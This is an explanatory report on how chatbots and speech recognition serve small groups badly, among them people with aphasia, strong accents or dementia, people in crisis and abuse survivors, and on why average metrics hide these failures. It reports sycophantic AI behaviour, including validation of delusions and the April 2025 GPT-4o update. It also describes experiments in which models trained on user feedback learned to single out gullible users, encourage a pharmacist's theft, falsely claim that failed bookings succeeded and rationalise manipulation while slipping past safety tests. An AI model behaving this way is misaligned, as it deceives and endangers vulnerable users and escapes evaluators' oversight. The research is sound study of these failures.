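Whisper had the third-lowest error rate of the six services for anomic aphasia but the highest for global aphasia, so a clinic that picked it based on its results with milder cases would get the least accurate service for its most severely affected patients.

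The dysarthria results are recent, and error rates rose steeply with severity, but only four speakers had severe dysarthria. Their average error rates ranged from 49% to 78%. GPT-4o also sometimes drifted into other languages when it transcribed severe dysarthria. Instructing it to transcribe the English speech word for word cut its error rate from 60% to about 53%, so its default behaviour caused part of the problem, but most of the errors remained.

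Error rates do not fully capture what users want from a transcript. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia which transcript style they preferred, and all six chose the one that removed filler words, fragments and repetitions. They felt it best reflected what they had meant to say. Leaving out hesitations might also improve a chatbot's answers, since halting text affects them.

### Accents

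Speech recognition still makes more errors with strong accents. In *CARB* (2026), word error rates were 1.4 to 2.3 times as high for heavily accented English as for native speech. Newer models that combine speech and language processing may do better. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that most of the models it tested transcribed speech and answered spoken questions about equally well across demographic groups, although one did noticeably worse with accented audio.

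Accurate transcription does not guarantee equally good answers, though. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to ask three speech models the same questions in six English accents. These models process the audio directly, so their answers can depend on the voice as well as the words. Two of them transcribed every accent with similar accuracy.

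Eighteen people then ranked the written answers without knowing which accent had prompted them. They found answers to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than answers to US English. These answers were just as polite but tended to offer vaguer advice. Answers to Indian English received the highest ratings, so the models did not simply favour native speakers.

An LLM judge detected a similar pattern but understated it. When it scored each answer separately, it found no significant difference between accents, so an evaluator who relied on those scores would have concluded that accent didn't matter. When it compared answers in pairs, only the disadvantage for Eastern European accents was clear.

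There were only two cloned voices for each accent, one male and one female, so the models may have been reacting to a particular voice rather than to the accent. Of the 879 answers that the judge rated as unhelpful, Qwen3-Omni wrote only four, and the other two models wrote the rest. As in the dialect experiments in text, the models could treat a group differently without identifying it. When researchers asked them to name the speaker's accent, they answered "US English" 95% of the time.

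### Older voices and dementia

Age alone is a crude way to define a group, though *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) still finds a gap in recognition for older speakers of English and Chinese. In *WildElder* (2025), a study of older Chinese speakers, error rates were fairly stable between 70 and 85 and rose sharply after that. Tay and colleagues use English recordings of "older adults" that include speakers from age 50. A good result for such a broad group could hide failures for people in their nineties.

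Dementia seems to affect speech recognition more than mild memory problems do. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa, such as a request to turn on the bedroom light. They transcribed the recordings with two versions of Whisper. After adjusting for age and other factors, the word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for people with normal cognition, but no higher for people with mild cognitive impairment. Quieter speech, changes in voice quality and pauses all helped to predict the errors.

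The gap was smaller with the larger of the two Whisper versions, and Cohn and colleagues did not test the largest ones, so current assistants may do better. But the study left out four people with severe impairment, who had struggled to read the commands aloud. Everyone else read from a script, which is easier to transcribe than spontaneous speech. *WhisperD* (2025) reports that Whisper sometimes returned nothing when a person with dementia spoke quietly, and made up text when it could not recognize their speech.

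This is thin evidence about older users. The dementia result comes from 25 people reading short commands, and none of these tests examined a chatbot's replies. They can't show whether a model would detect that a user had already asked about the same tablets twice, or would warn someone about to send money to a scammer.

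## How often do deployed chatbots fail people in crisis, and did ordinary metrics show it?

OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users may be in crisis, but it has not said how often ChatGPT fails them in real conversations. In tests built around such users, the share of bad answers ranges from a few per cent to more than half, depending on the model, the crisis and how strictly the testers judge. Ordinary metrics gave little warning, because health benchmarks contain very few questions about suicide and users tend to rate the more worrying conversations higher.

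A crisis is temporary, unlike a native language or most disabilities, so a person can belong to this user group one week and not the next.

### How many people are in crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (a state of extreme energy and overconfidence). About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT, though the categories overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first group comes to about 560,000 people and the other two to about 1.2 million each.

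ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares of users showing these signs haven't changed, about 700,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million show signs of suicidal planning. These numbers are rough, partly because any screen for such a rare state also flags many people who are not in it. Because crises come and go, more people will have one over a year than in any single week.

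These percentages measure the size of the group, not how well ChatGPT responds to it. OpenAI's estimate is compatible with ChatGPT answering 1% of the 560,000 people badly, which would be 5,600 people a week, or half of them, which would be 280,000. An average over all messages would not show the difference, because only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if every reply to those messages were bad, the average failure rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

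### GPT-5 before and after an update

A developer has to test a model on conversations with people in crisis to learn how it responds to them. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians and tested GPT-5 on over 1,000 difficult conversations in each of the three areas. An automated grader checked whether the responses complied with OpenAI's guidelines. The table compares the August 2025 version with the October version that replaced it.

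| | Share of weekly users | Compliance, August version | Compliance, October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

The August model, which was ChatGPT's default for about two months, failed almost three-quarters of the hard test cases on psychosis and mania. It did best on suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered. OpenAI added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to those tests only with this update. The model did worst where OpenAI had not been testing routinely, though three areas are too few to prove a pattern.

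OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw out a bad response, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT fails each group, and it should fail less often in ordinary use. For real conversations, OpenAI reports only relative changes: responses that broke its guidelines fell by about 65% in the first two areas and 80% in emotional reliance. A 65% drop could mean a fall from 30% to 10.5%, or from 3% to about 1%.

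Clinicians also compared the new model's responses with those of GPT-4o, an older model, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones. This is a smaller improvement than the automated scores suggest, although the two comparisons used different baseline models. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses, which is too little agreement to support the precision of a score in the nineties.

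### Tests with simulated patients

General health benchmarks barely cover users in crisis. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that suicidal thoughts came up in 0.39% of the benchmark questions it analysed and self-harm in 0.19%. Only nine of the 73 questions about suicidal thoughts came from benchmarks made up of conversations, and most of the rest came from forum posts.

Several teams have therefore built tests with simulated users, which are language models that play the user's part. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, describes an audit with 30 simulated users. Each had one of five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each user talked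 to nine chatbots three times each, which produced 810 conversations. An LLM judge scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Among users with mental disorders, the chatbots behaved worst with those who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The audit also included psychologically healthy users with the same six aims, a comparison that the disability benchmark DisaBench lacked. The chatbots scored significantly better with the healthy users, so the requests alone do not explain the worse behavior.

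Scores also got worse as conversations went on, especially in mania and psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues think this happens because chatbots offer the kind of support most people find helpful. Agreement and encouragement may comfort someone who is sad but can strengthen a delusion in someone with psychosis. Testing one reply at a time would miss much of this.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. Its average of 1.02 was close to the best possible score, and it was safe with nearly every type of user. GPT-5 came second with 3.02, but its behaviour varied more between types of user. Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok.

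The absolute scores depend on the test's design. When GPT-5 was used as both simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with clinicians' ratings (0.49), though two clinicians agreed with each other even less (0.41). The simulated users were also told to provoke unsafe replies, so the audit can show which users are at greater risk but not how often chatbots fail real patients.

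*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for newer models. It tested 33 models in 125 configurations on the same 200 simulated patients, whose problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100. Scores for handling risk varied more, from 52 to 96, mainly because some models rarely asked follow-up questions to find out how much danger a person was in. The overall score hid this weakness because it averaged across skills, not because it averaged across users.

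In K-Bench, chatbots scored an average of 96.8 with patients at low risk and 96.4 with those in imminent danger. This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots fail the most endangered people most often, but the comparison used the overall score, which is so close to the maximum for most models that it might not show a serious problem with a few patients.

A chatbot with a high average score can still handle many conversations badly. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score in K-Bench, but *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports high-intensity harm rates of 10% to 23% for it and 8% to 12% for Claude. Both did well when a simulated teenage girl expressed suicidal thoughts, asking about her intentions in their first response. Grok 4.3 validated her harmful beliefs, but its reply would have passed an automated check for crisis line numbers because it included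 them.

In tests by the company Mpathic, six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers 150 conversations per chatbot in which a user turned down the suggestion to seek help. The potentially harmful responses included dropping the subject and offering the chatbot itself as a substitute for other help.

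Evidence from real conversations is scarcer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that when users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases. When users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two different figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33.3%. The study looked at people who had been through delusional spirals, so its results probably overstate how often chatbots fail people in crisis generally.

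### Questions from people facing abuse

Advice that is harmless for most people can endanger someone whose abusive partner reads their messages, tracks their car or controls their accounts. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) put questions about this kind of abuse to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots designed for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. The questions came from Reddit, Quora and earlier research with survivors.

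Experts judged 86% of 268 chatbot responses to be inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. One important omission was enough for a response to count. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 54% for GPT-4o, a general chatbot, to 74% for Aimee, which was designed for survivors.

The most common safety problem was a missing warning. In 88 cases, a chatbot did not warn the user against alerting the abuser while collecting evidence, and in 80 it did not mention that changing settings or accounts could make the abuser more violent or controlling. Chatbots also suggested measures that could not work, such as using a VPN (which hides a user's internet address) against spyware already on the phone.

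The prompts for GPT-4o and Claude described the user as a victim of abuse and included a request for solutions that put safety first, so missing information is a poorer explanation here than in the first test of *Safe for Whom?*. The models may have lacked sufficient knowledge about abuse, which would make this partly a failure of capability.

The study has no comparison with ordinary security questions, so it can't show how much worse survivors fare than other users. Prakash and colleagues also looked at only one reply per question and tested older models that do not reason at length before answering, so newer models may do better. But security answers are usually judged by whether they would protect an account from a stranger, and that measure would miss the most common problem in this study.

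### What 1.5 million Claude conversations show

The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest, so that no researcher had to read them.

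The study looks for three ways a chatbot could weaken a person's control over their life. In reality distortion, Claude confirms a false belief, for example that intelligence agencies are following the user. In value judgement distortion, the user lets Claude make moral judgements, such as whether a partner is "toxic". In action distortion, the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner messages exactly as Claude wrote them.

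Sharma and colleagues mostly measured a conversation's potential to have this effect. They also looked for signs that the effect had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. The table shows both as shares of all conversations.

| | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | about 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
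| Action distortion | about 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

The last row looks odd because the researchers searched for signs of actual effects in moderate cases as well as severe ones. The true rates are probably higher, since a person who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude, and a person with a false belief may not realise it is false. The figures for potential effects are not failure rates, because someone can ask Claude for help with a difficult message, send its draft unchanged and be glad they did.

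About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate threat to the user's safety. Conversations with more vulnerable users more often had the potential for distortion. Some of this link may arise because the same model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same text. The figures count conversations rather than people, so a few users who talk to Claude all day could account for many of these conversations.

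About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The average for all conversations was at most about 2%, based on adding up the rates in Anthropic's summary. Software development made up around 40% of conversations, which pulled the average down.

### Users rated the worrying conversations higher

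Claude users can rate conversations with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, for each of the three kinds of distortion. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked.

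Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or moral judgements in ways that did not fit their values, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Someone who now believes the government is following them may be grateful to the chatbot for agreeing. A developer who looked only at ratings would conclude that Claude had served this person especially well.

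Such ratings could cause harm if developers trained on them directly, and a model might learn to treat susceptible users differently. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard preference model, which serves as the reward model in training, favours this kind of behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit it, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer. The chosen answers were neither much better nor much worse than answers picked at random. The preference model did not favour this behaviour, as users apparently did, but it did not discourage it either.

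### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good, including those of its behaviour. In an A/B test, a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the evaluation and A/B test results,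 despite the testers' reports.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of feedback, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

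The change in behaviour was general enough for testers to notice before release and for OpenAI to recognise within two days, so this failure was not hidden in a small group. A simple sycophancy test, averaged over all users, would probably have caught it.

The harm may still have been concentrated in a small group of users. Excessive praise is a nuisance for most people, but encouragement to act on impulse could be dangerous for someone in a manic episode. We can't check this because neither of OpenAI's accounts breaks the results down by type of user. Even a breakdown of the A/B test might not have revealed the danger, because the test largely measured approval. If users in crisis behaved like the Claude users with false beliefs, they would have been among the most satisfied.

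## How could training produce a model that misbehaves with only a few people?

Training can give too little weight to a small group of users, or it can teach a model to exploit them. The first can happen when training minimises average error, or when a reward model learns from the pooled judgements of people who mostly belong to other groups. A model can learn to exploit a small group only if it is trained on feedback from the users themselves and has some clue about who is writing. This happened in a 2024 experiment with simulated users.

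### A small group carries little weight

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The loss is normally an average over all training examples, so a group counts in proportion to its share of them. Suppose dialect speakers wrote 1% of the examples, and a change to the model would lower the loss on their examples by 0.5 but raise it on everyone else's by 0.01. The average loss would rise by 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0049, so training would not make this change, even though it would help each dialect speaker fifty times as much as it would hurt anyone else.

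The small weight does lasting damage only if improving the model for one group makes it worse for another. A large model can often learn a dialect without getting worse at standard English, in which case the low weight mainly slows learning. Developers can give the group's examples more weight by repeating them, but they first have to identify them.

### The majority sets the reward

Reward models bring in a different problem, because people can want different answers to the same question. A standard reward model gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

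P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose a user describes a risky plan, and raters choose between answer A, which is encouraging, and answer B, which is cautious. The table shows two groups of raters and the difference between the answers' scores that would fit each group's choices.

| | Share of ratings | How often they prefer A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
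| Majority | 90% | 80% | +1.39 |
| Minority | 10% | 10% | −2.20 |
| Everyone pooled | 100% | 73% | +0.99 |

A reward model trained without data on who gave each rating learns the pooled figure, so it scores A about one point higher than B for everyone. B would score higher only if the minority supplied more than 43% of the ratings.

Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the majority's preference. It usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The best strategy multiplies the original model's odds of giving A rather than B by e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β). Raters preferred A 73% of the time, but if the original model gave both answers equally often, a β of 0.1 makes A about 21,000 times as likely as B, so practically every user gets A.

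*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. The mismatch between the shared reward and a group's own reward has a lower bound, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the ratings shrinks. The bound is proportional to 1 − *w*, where *w* is the group's share, so it is almost the same for a group with 1% of the ratings as for one with 10%. For small groups, the bound therefore depends much more on how unusual their preferences are than on their exact size.

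They also trained reward models on the choices of two groups with different tastes, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When the groups were equally large, the reward model correctly predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 48.8%, which is worse than guessing. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6% for the first group and 42.0% for the second. On a test with the same ten-to-one mix, overall accuracy would be about 69%, the same as with equal groups, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the decline for the smaller group.

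### Do real raters prefer validation?

Pooled ratings are especially dangerous to vulnerable users if most raters like validation that harms a few users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for such a preference in three public sets of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Part of this difference was legitimate, because raters often preferred agreement when the user was right.

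The results varied most between datasets when users made mistaken moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on answers, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of validation. In Community Alignment, which uses raters from five countries, it was 2.3 points against. A reward model can therefore learn opposite preferences depending on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge.

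Language models now do much of this rating, and their instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rules rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small Llama model trained on rules for 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% after training on rules for the opposite values. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

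### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF optimizes the reward for the worst-off group instead of the average. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing, so nobody has to label the raters in advance. At each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the chat model to raise that reward.

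In three tests with pairs of simulated groups, the MaxMin models beat the original model in 55% to 58% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 56% to 60% by the second's. Models trained the usual way on a ten-to-one mix scored about as well with the majority but only 45% to 46% with the minority. This comparison overstates MaxMin's advantage, because the MaxMin models seem to have learned from equally large groups. Ordinary training on equal groups reached 52% to 54% for the second group, and MaxMin's remaining lead of 2 to 8 points was measured on only 50 prompts.

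A group that makes up 1% of raters would also be much harder to find than these two groups, which had clearly different tastes. MaxMin-RLHF assumes that a group's ratings reflect its interests. If some users gave a thumbs up to advice that harmed them, the method would count the model as serving them well once it gave that advice.

### How a model can gain by treating people differently

Suppose 98% of users give honest advice a thumbs up 80% of the time and reckless encouragement a thumbs up 10% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest advice 20% of the time and of reckless encouragement 90% of the time. A model that is honest with everyone earns approval in 78.8% of conversations, and one that recklessly encourages everyone earns it in 11.6%. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each the kind of answer it prefers earns approval in 80.2%.

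The gain from tailoring is only 1.4 points, but tailoring loses nothing with the other 98%, so the small group's low weight does not protect it. The model does need good evidence about the user, because with these numbers encouragement is the better choice only when the user is more likely than not to belong to the 2%. A clue would have to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else to meet that threshold.

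Researchers had worried about this incentive in systems that recommend news and social media posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that learned to earn more clicks by polarising users with its early suggestions, because polarised users responded more predictably to later ones. A chatbot could earn more approval without changing its users, just by finding those who already reward bad advice.

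### An experiment with gameable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn to misbehave with only a few users. They call a user "gameable" if a model can use harmful means to get positive feedback from that person. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and placed it in four settings.

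| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to put the user off booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
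| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the user and rate the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. They counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on these examples, collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

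When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering selling medicines from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users gameable. The chatbot's stored notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. Its answers differed in the same way between two users whose notes were identical except for their character traits.

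### Why tests and safety measures missed it

The trained models then took two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and those trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. This is probably because the test questions contain none of the clues that the models had learned to react to.

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

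Filtering worked better in some settings. GPT-4o mini read the conversations and removed those it considered harmful before the chatbot trained on them. In the therapy and politics settings, most of what passed the filter was harmless, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. The filter missed this even though it was given the hidden error and instructed to treat hiding it as deception.

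Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to think before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In some of its reasoning, it openly considered manipulating people for their own benefit. Training had not included this kind of reasoning and had rewarded only the model's replies.

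### How far do simulated users matter?

A language model played all the users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, so the feedback may not have been realistic. They reply that it only needs to be realistic for a small minority, since 2% of users was enough to produce the targeting. Some real users do seem to reward bad advice. Claude's users, for example, gave higher ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs. Williams and colleagues also considered an experiment with real people expensive and ethically difficult, and they point to a separate study in which training on feedback taught models to mislead human raters. The simulation is good evidence that this kind of targeting can develop, but it can't show how often it does.

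The result also depends on training with user feedback. Many developers instead pay annotators to compare answers, and Williams and colleagues argue that annotators are harder to target than users. The model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. This protection weakens when annotators chat with the model themselves, because their messages reveal something about them. It disappears when developers train on thumbs up and down from users, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update.

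A second objection is that the profiles practically pointed out the target by telling the model who was gullible. Williams and colleagues therefore ran further tests in which half the users were gameable. In one, the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the gameable users faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more cautious at first. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

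These results show that the model does not need an obvious hint. But liking red was a perfect clue in this experiment, and real clues are much less reliable. Mistakes also matter more when the group is small. If the same 75% and 20% rates held with 2% gameable users, more than nine in ten of the harmful conversations would involve other people, and ordinary testing would easily detect the problem. In practice, training would probably make the model more cautious, because it would get less approval when it encouraged the wrong people.

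### Are larger models more likely to target people?

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is small by current standards. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but did not test whether size itself affected the behaviour.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested this on 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings, made half the users gameable, and measured how much more harmful each model became with those users than with the others. Larger models targeted gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering) but more in the other two settings (+0.81 and +0.72).

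To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy setting. Once they told the models that they were therapists, larger models no longer targeted people more than smaller ones did. The pattern came close to that of the therapy setting only after they also stated the user's vulnerability outright and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to be more careful when a prompt openly describes someone as vulnerable, but better at noticing and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. This is worrying for real chatbots because people are more likely to reveal a vulnerability through how they write than to state it.

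Safety training protected some models. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no targeting. But good behaviour at the start did not reliably predict good behaviour later. One 4-billion-parameter chat model initially treated gameable and other users alike, but ended up targeting gameable users more than the two smallest models in its family did.

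Most standard safety tests also failed to predict which models would misbehave. A sycophancy test was the exception, but only in the advice setting, where less sycophantic models targeted people less. It did not predict the results well in the therapy setting. These correlations come from only 11 models, all of them old and small, so they don't show what would happen with a current frontier model.

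The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model write five answers to the same prompt and learn from their relative scores, so training could only reinforce behaviour the model already showed fairly often. The 2024 experiment picked the most successful conversations from a much larger pool, so rare harmful answers were more likely to enter the training data.

### Memory and personalisation

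A chatbot that remembers its users has more clues about each of them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn what each person wants instead of an average. This would stop the majority from deciding for everyone, but the paper acknowledges that such a model could also tailor manipulation to a person's emotional vulnerabilities. In an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI listed memory among the changes that may have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

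Several studies have measured how personal information affects finished models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students and condensed each student's history into a memory profile. They then asked five models about conflicts in which the user was at fault, according to the Reddit community where the stories first appeared. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong in 30% of its answers. Adding the profiles raised this failure rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profiles made no significant difference to GPT-5.1, so a model can use a profile without becoming more sycophantic.

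Full chat histories had a smaller effect than profiles on most of the models, including Gemini (12 points) and Claude (2 points). The prompt that introduced the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect when they tested 14 models with invented users. Placing a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to the match between the profile and the question.

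The models also failed some users more often than others before they saw any profile. They agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to it. Raters in the human preference data also favoured validation more strongly in conversations with users who seemed closed to disagreement, so training could have taught the models this habit, though the study did not test that link.

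Personalisation mostly seems to make models more sycophantic in general, not just with particular people. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and repeated each under 20 personal contexts. Only 5.5% of the questions showed sycophancy tied to specific profiles, while 57.8% showed a general tendency. The general kind is easier to catch, because an ordinary test with a few varied profiles would reveal it.

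Other effects of personalisation did depend on who the user was. When Wang and colleagues asked models for advice on behalf of 50 invented people, the models left out useful options, and which ones they left out varied with the person's gender, age and physical health. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options when it was given no profile of the person and 34% when it was given one, and a user would have no way of noticing what was missing.

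Asking a model to first consider whether it needs the user's personal information only partly prevents sycophancy. On a scale where 100 means no sycophancy, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.8 without personal information and 14.9 with a profile and stored memories. Adding this step raised the lower score to 34.0.

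## When does the average give a fair picture?

A low average failure rate is good evidence that a large group is safe, provided the test includes that group. It is much weaker evidence for a group that makes up one in a thousand users, because the average can be very low even if the model constantly fails that group. Relying on averages can still be reasonable. When OpenAI changed only the user's name, ChatGPT's answers hardly differed, and some published estimates of the gaps between groups are probably too high. But better models have not reliably closed the gap for the groups they serve worst.

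### The highest failure rate a group could have

The average is the sum of every group's share of users multiplied by its failure rate. No failure rate can be negative, so one group's part of that sum can't be larger than the whole. Dividing by the group's share gives an upper limit:

group failure rate ≤ average failure rate / group's share of users

The table shows this limit for three averages.

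| Group's share of users | Average of 1% | Average of 0.1% | Average of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

A group's failure rate can reach the maximum the average allows only if the model never fails anyone outside the group. With an average of 0.1%, the maximum for a group that makes up 1% of users is 10%. If the model's failure rate for everyone else is 0.05%, the group's rate is about 5%.

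The same reasoning limits how many people a model can serve badly. If the average failure rate is 0.1%, at most 0.2% of users can belong to groups with a failure rate of 50% or more. This limit is the best argument for using averages, because a low average keeps the total number of failures small, although 0.2% of a billion users is still two million people.

To guarantee that a group's failure rate is at most 1%, the average failure rate has to be at most 1% of the group's share. For a group with a 1% share, the average can be at most 0.01%. For the 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the limit is 0.0007%, or seven failures in a million conversations.

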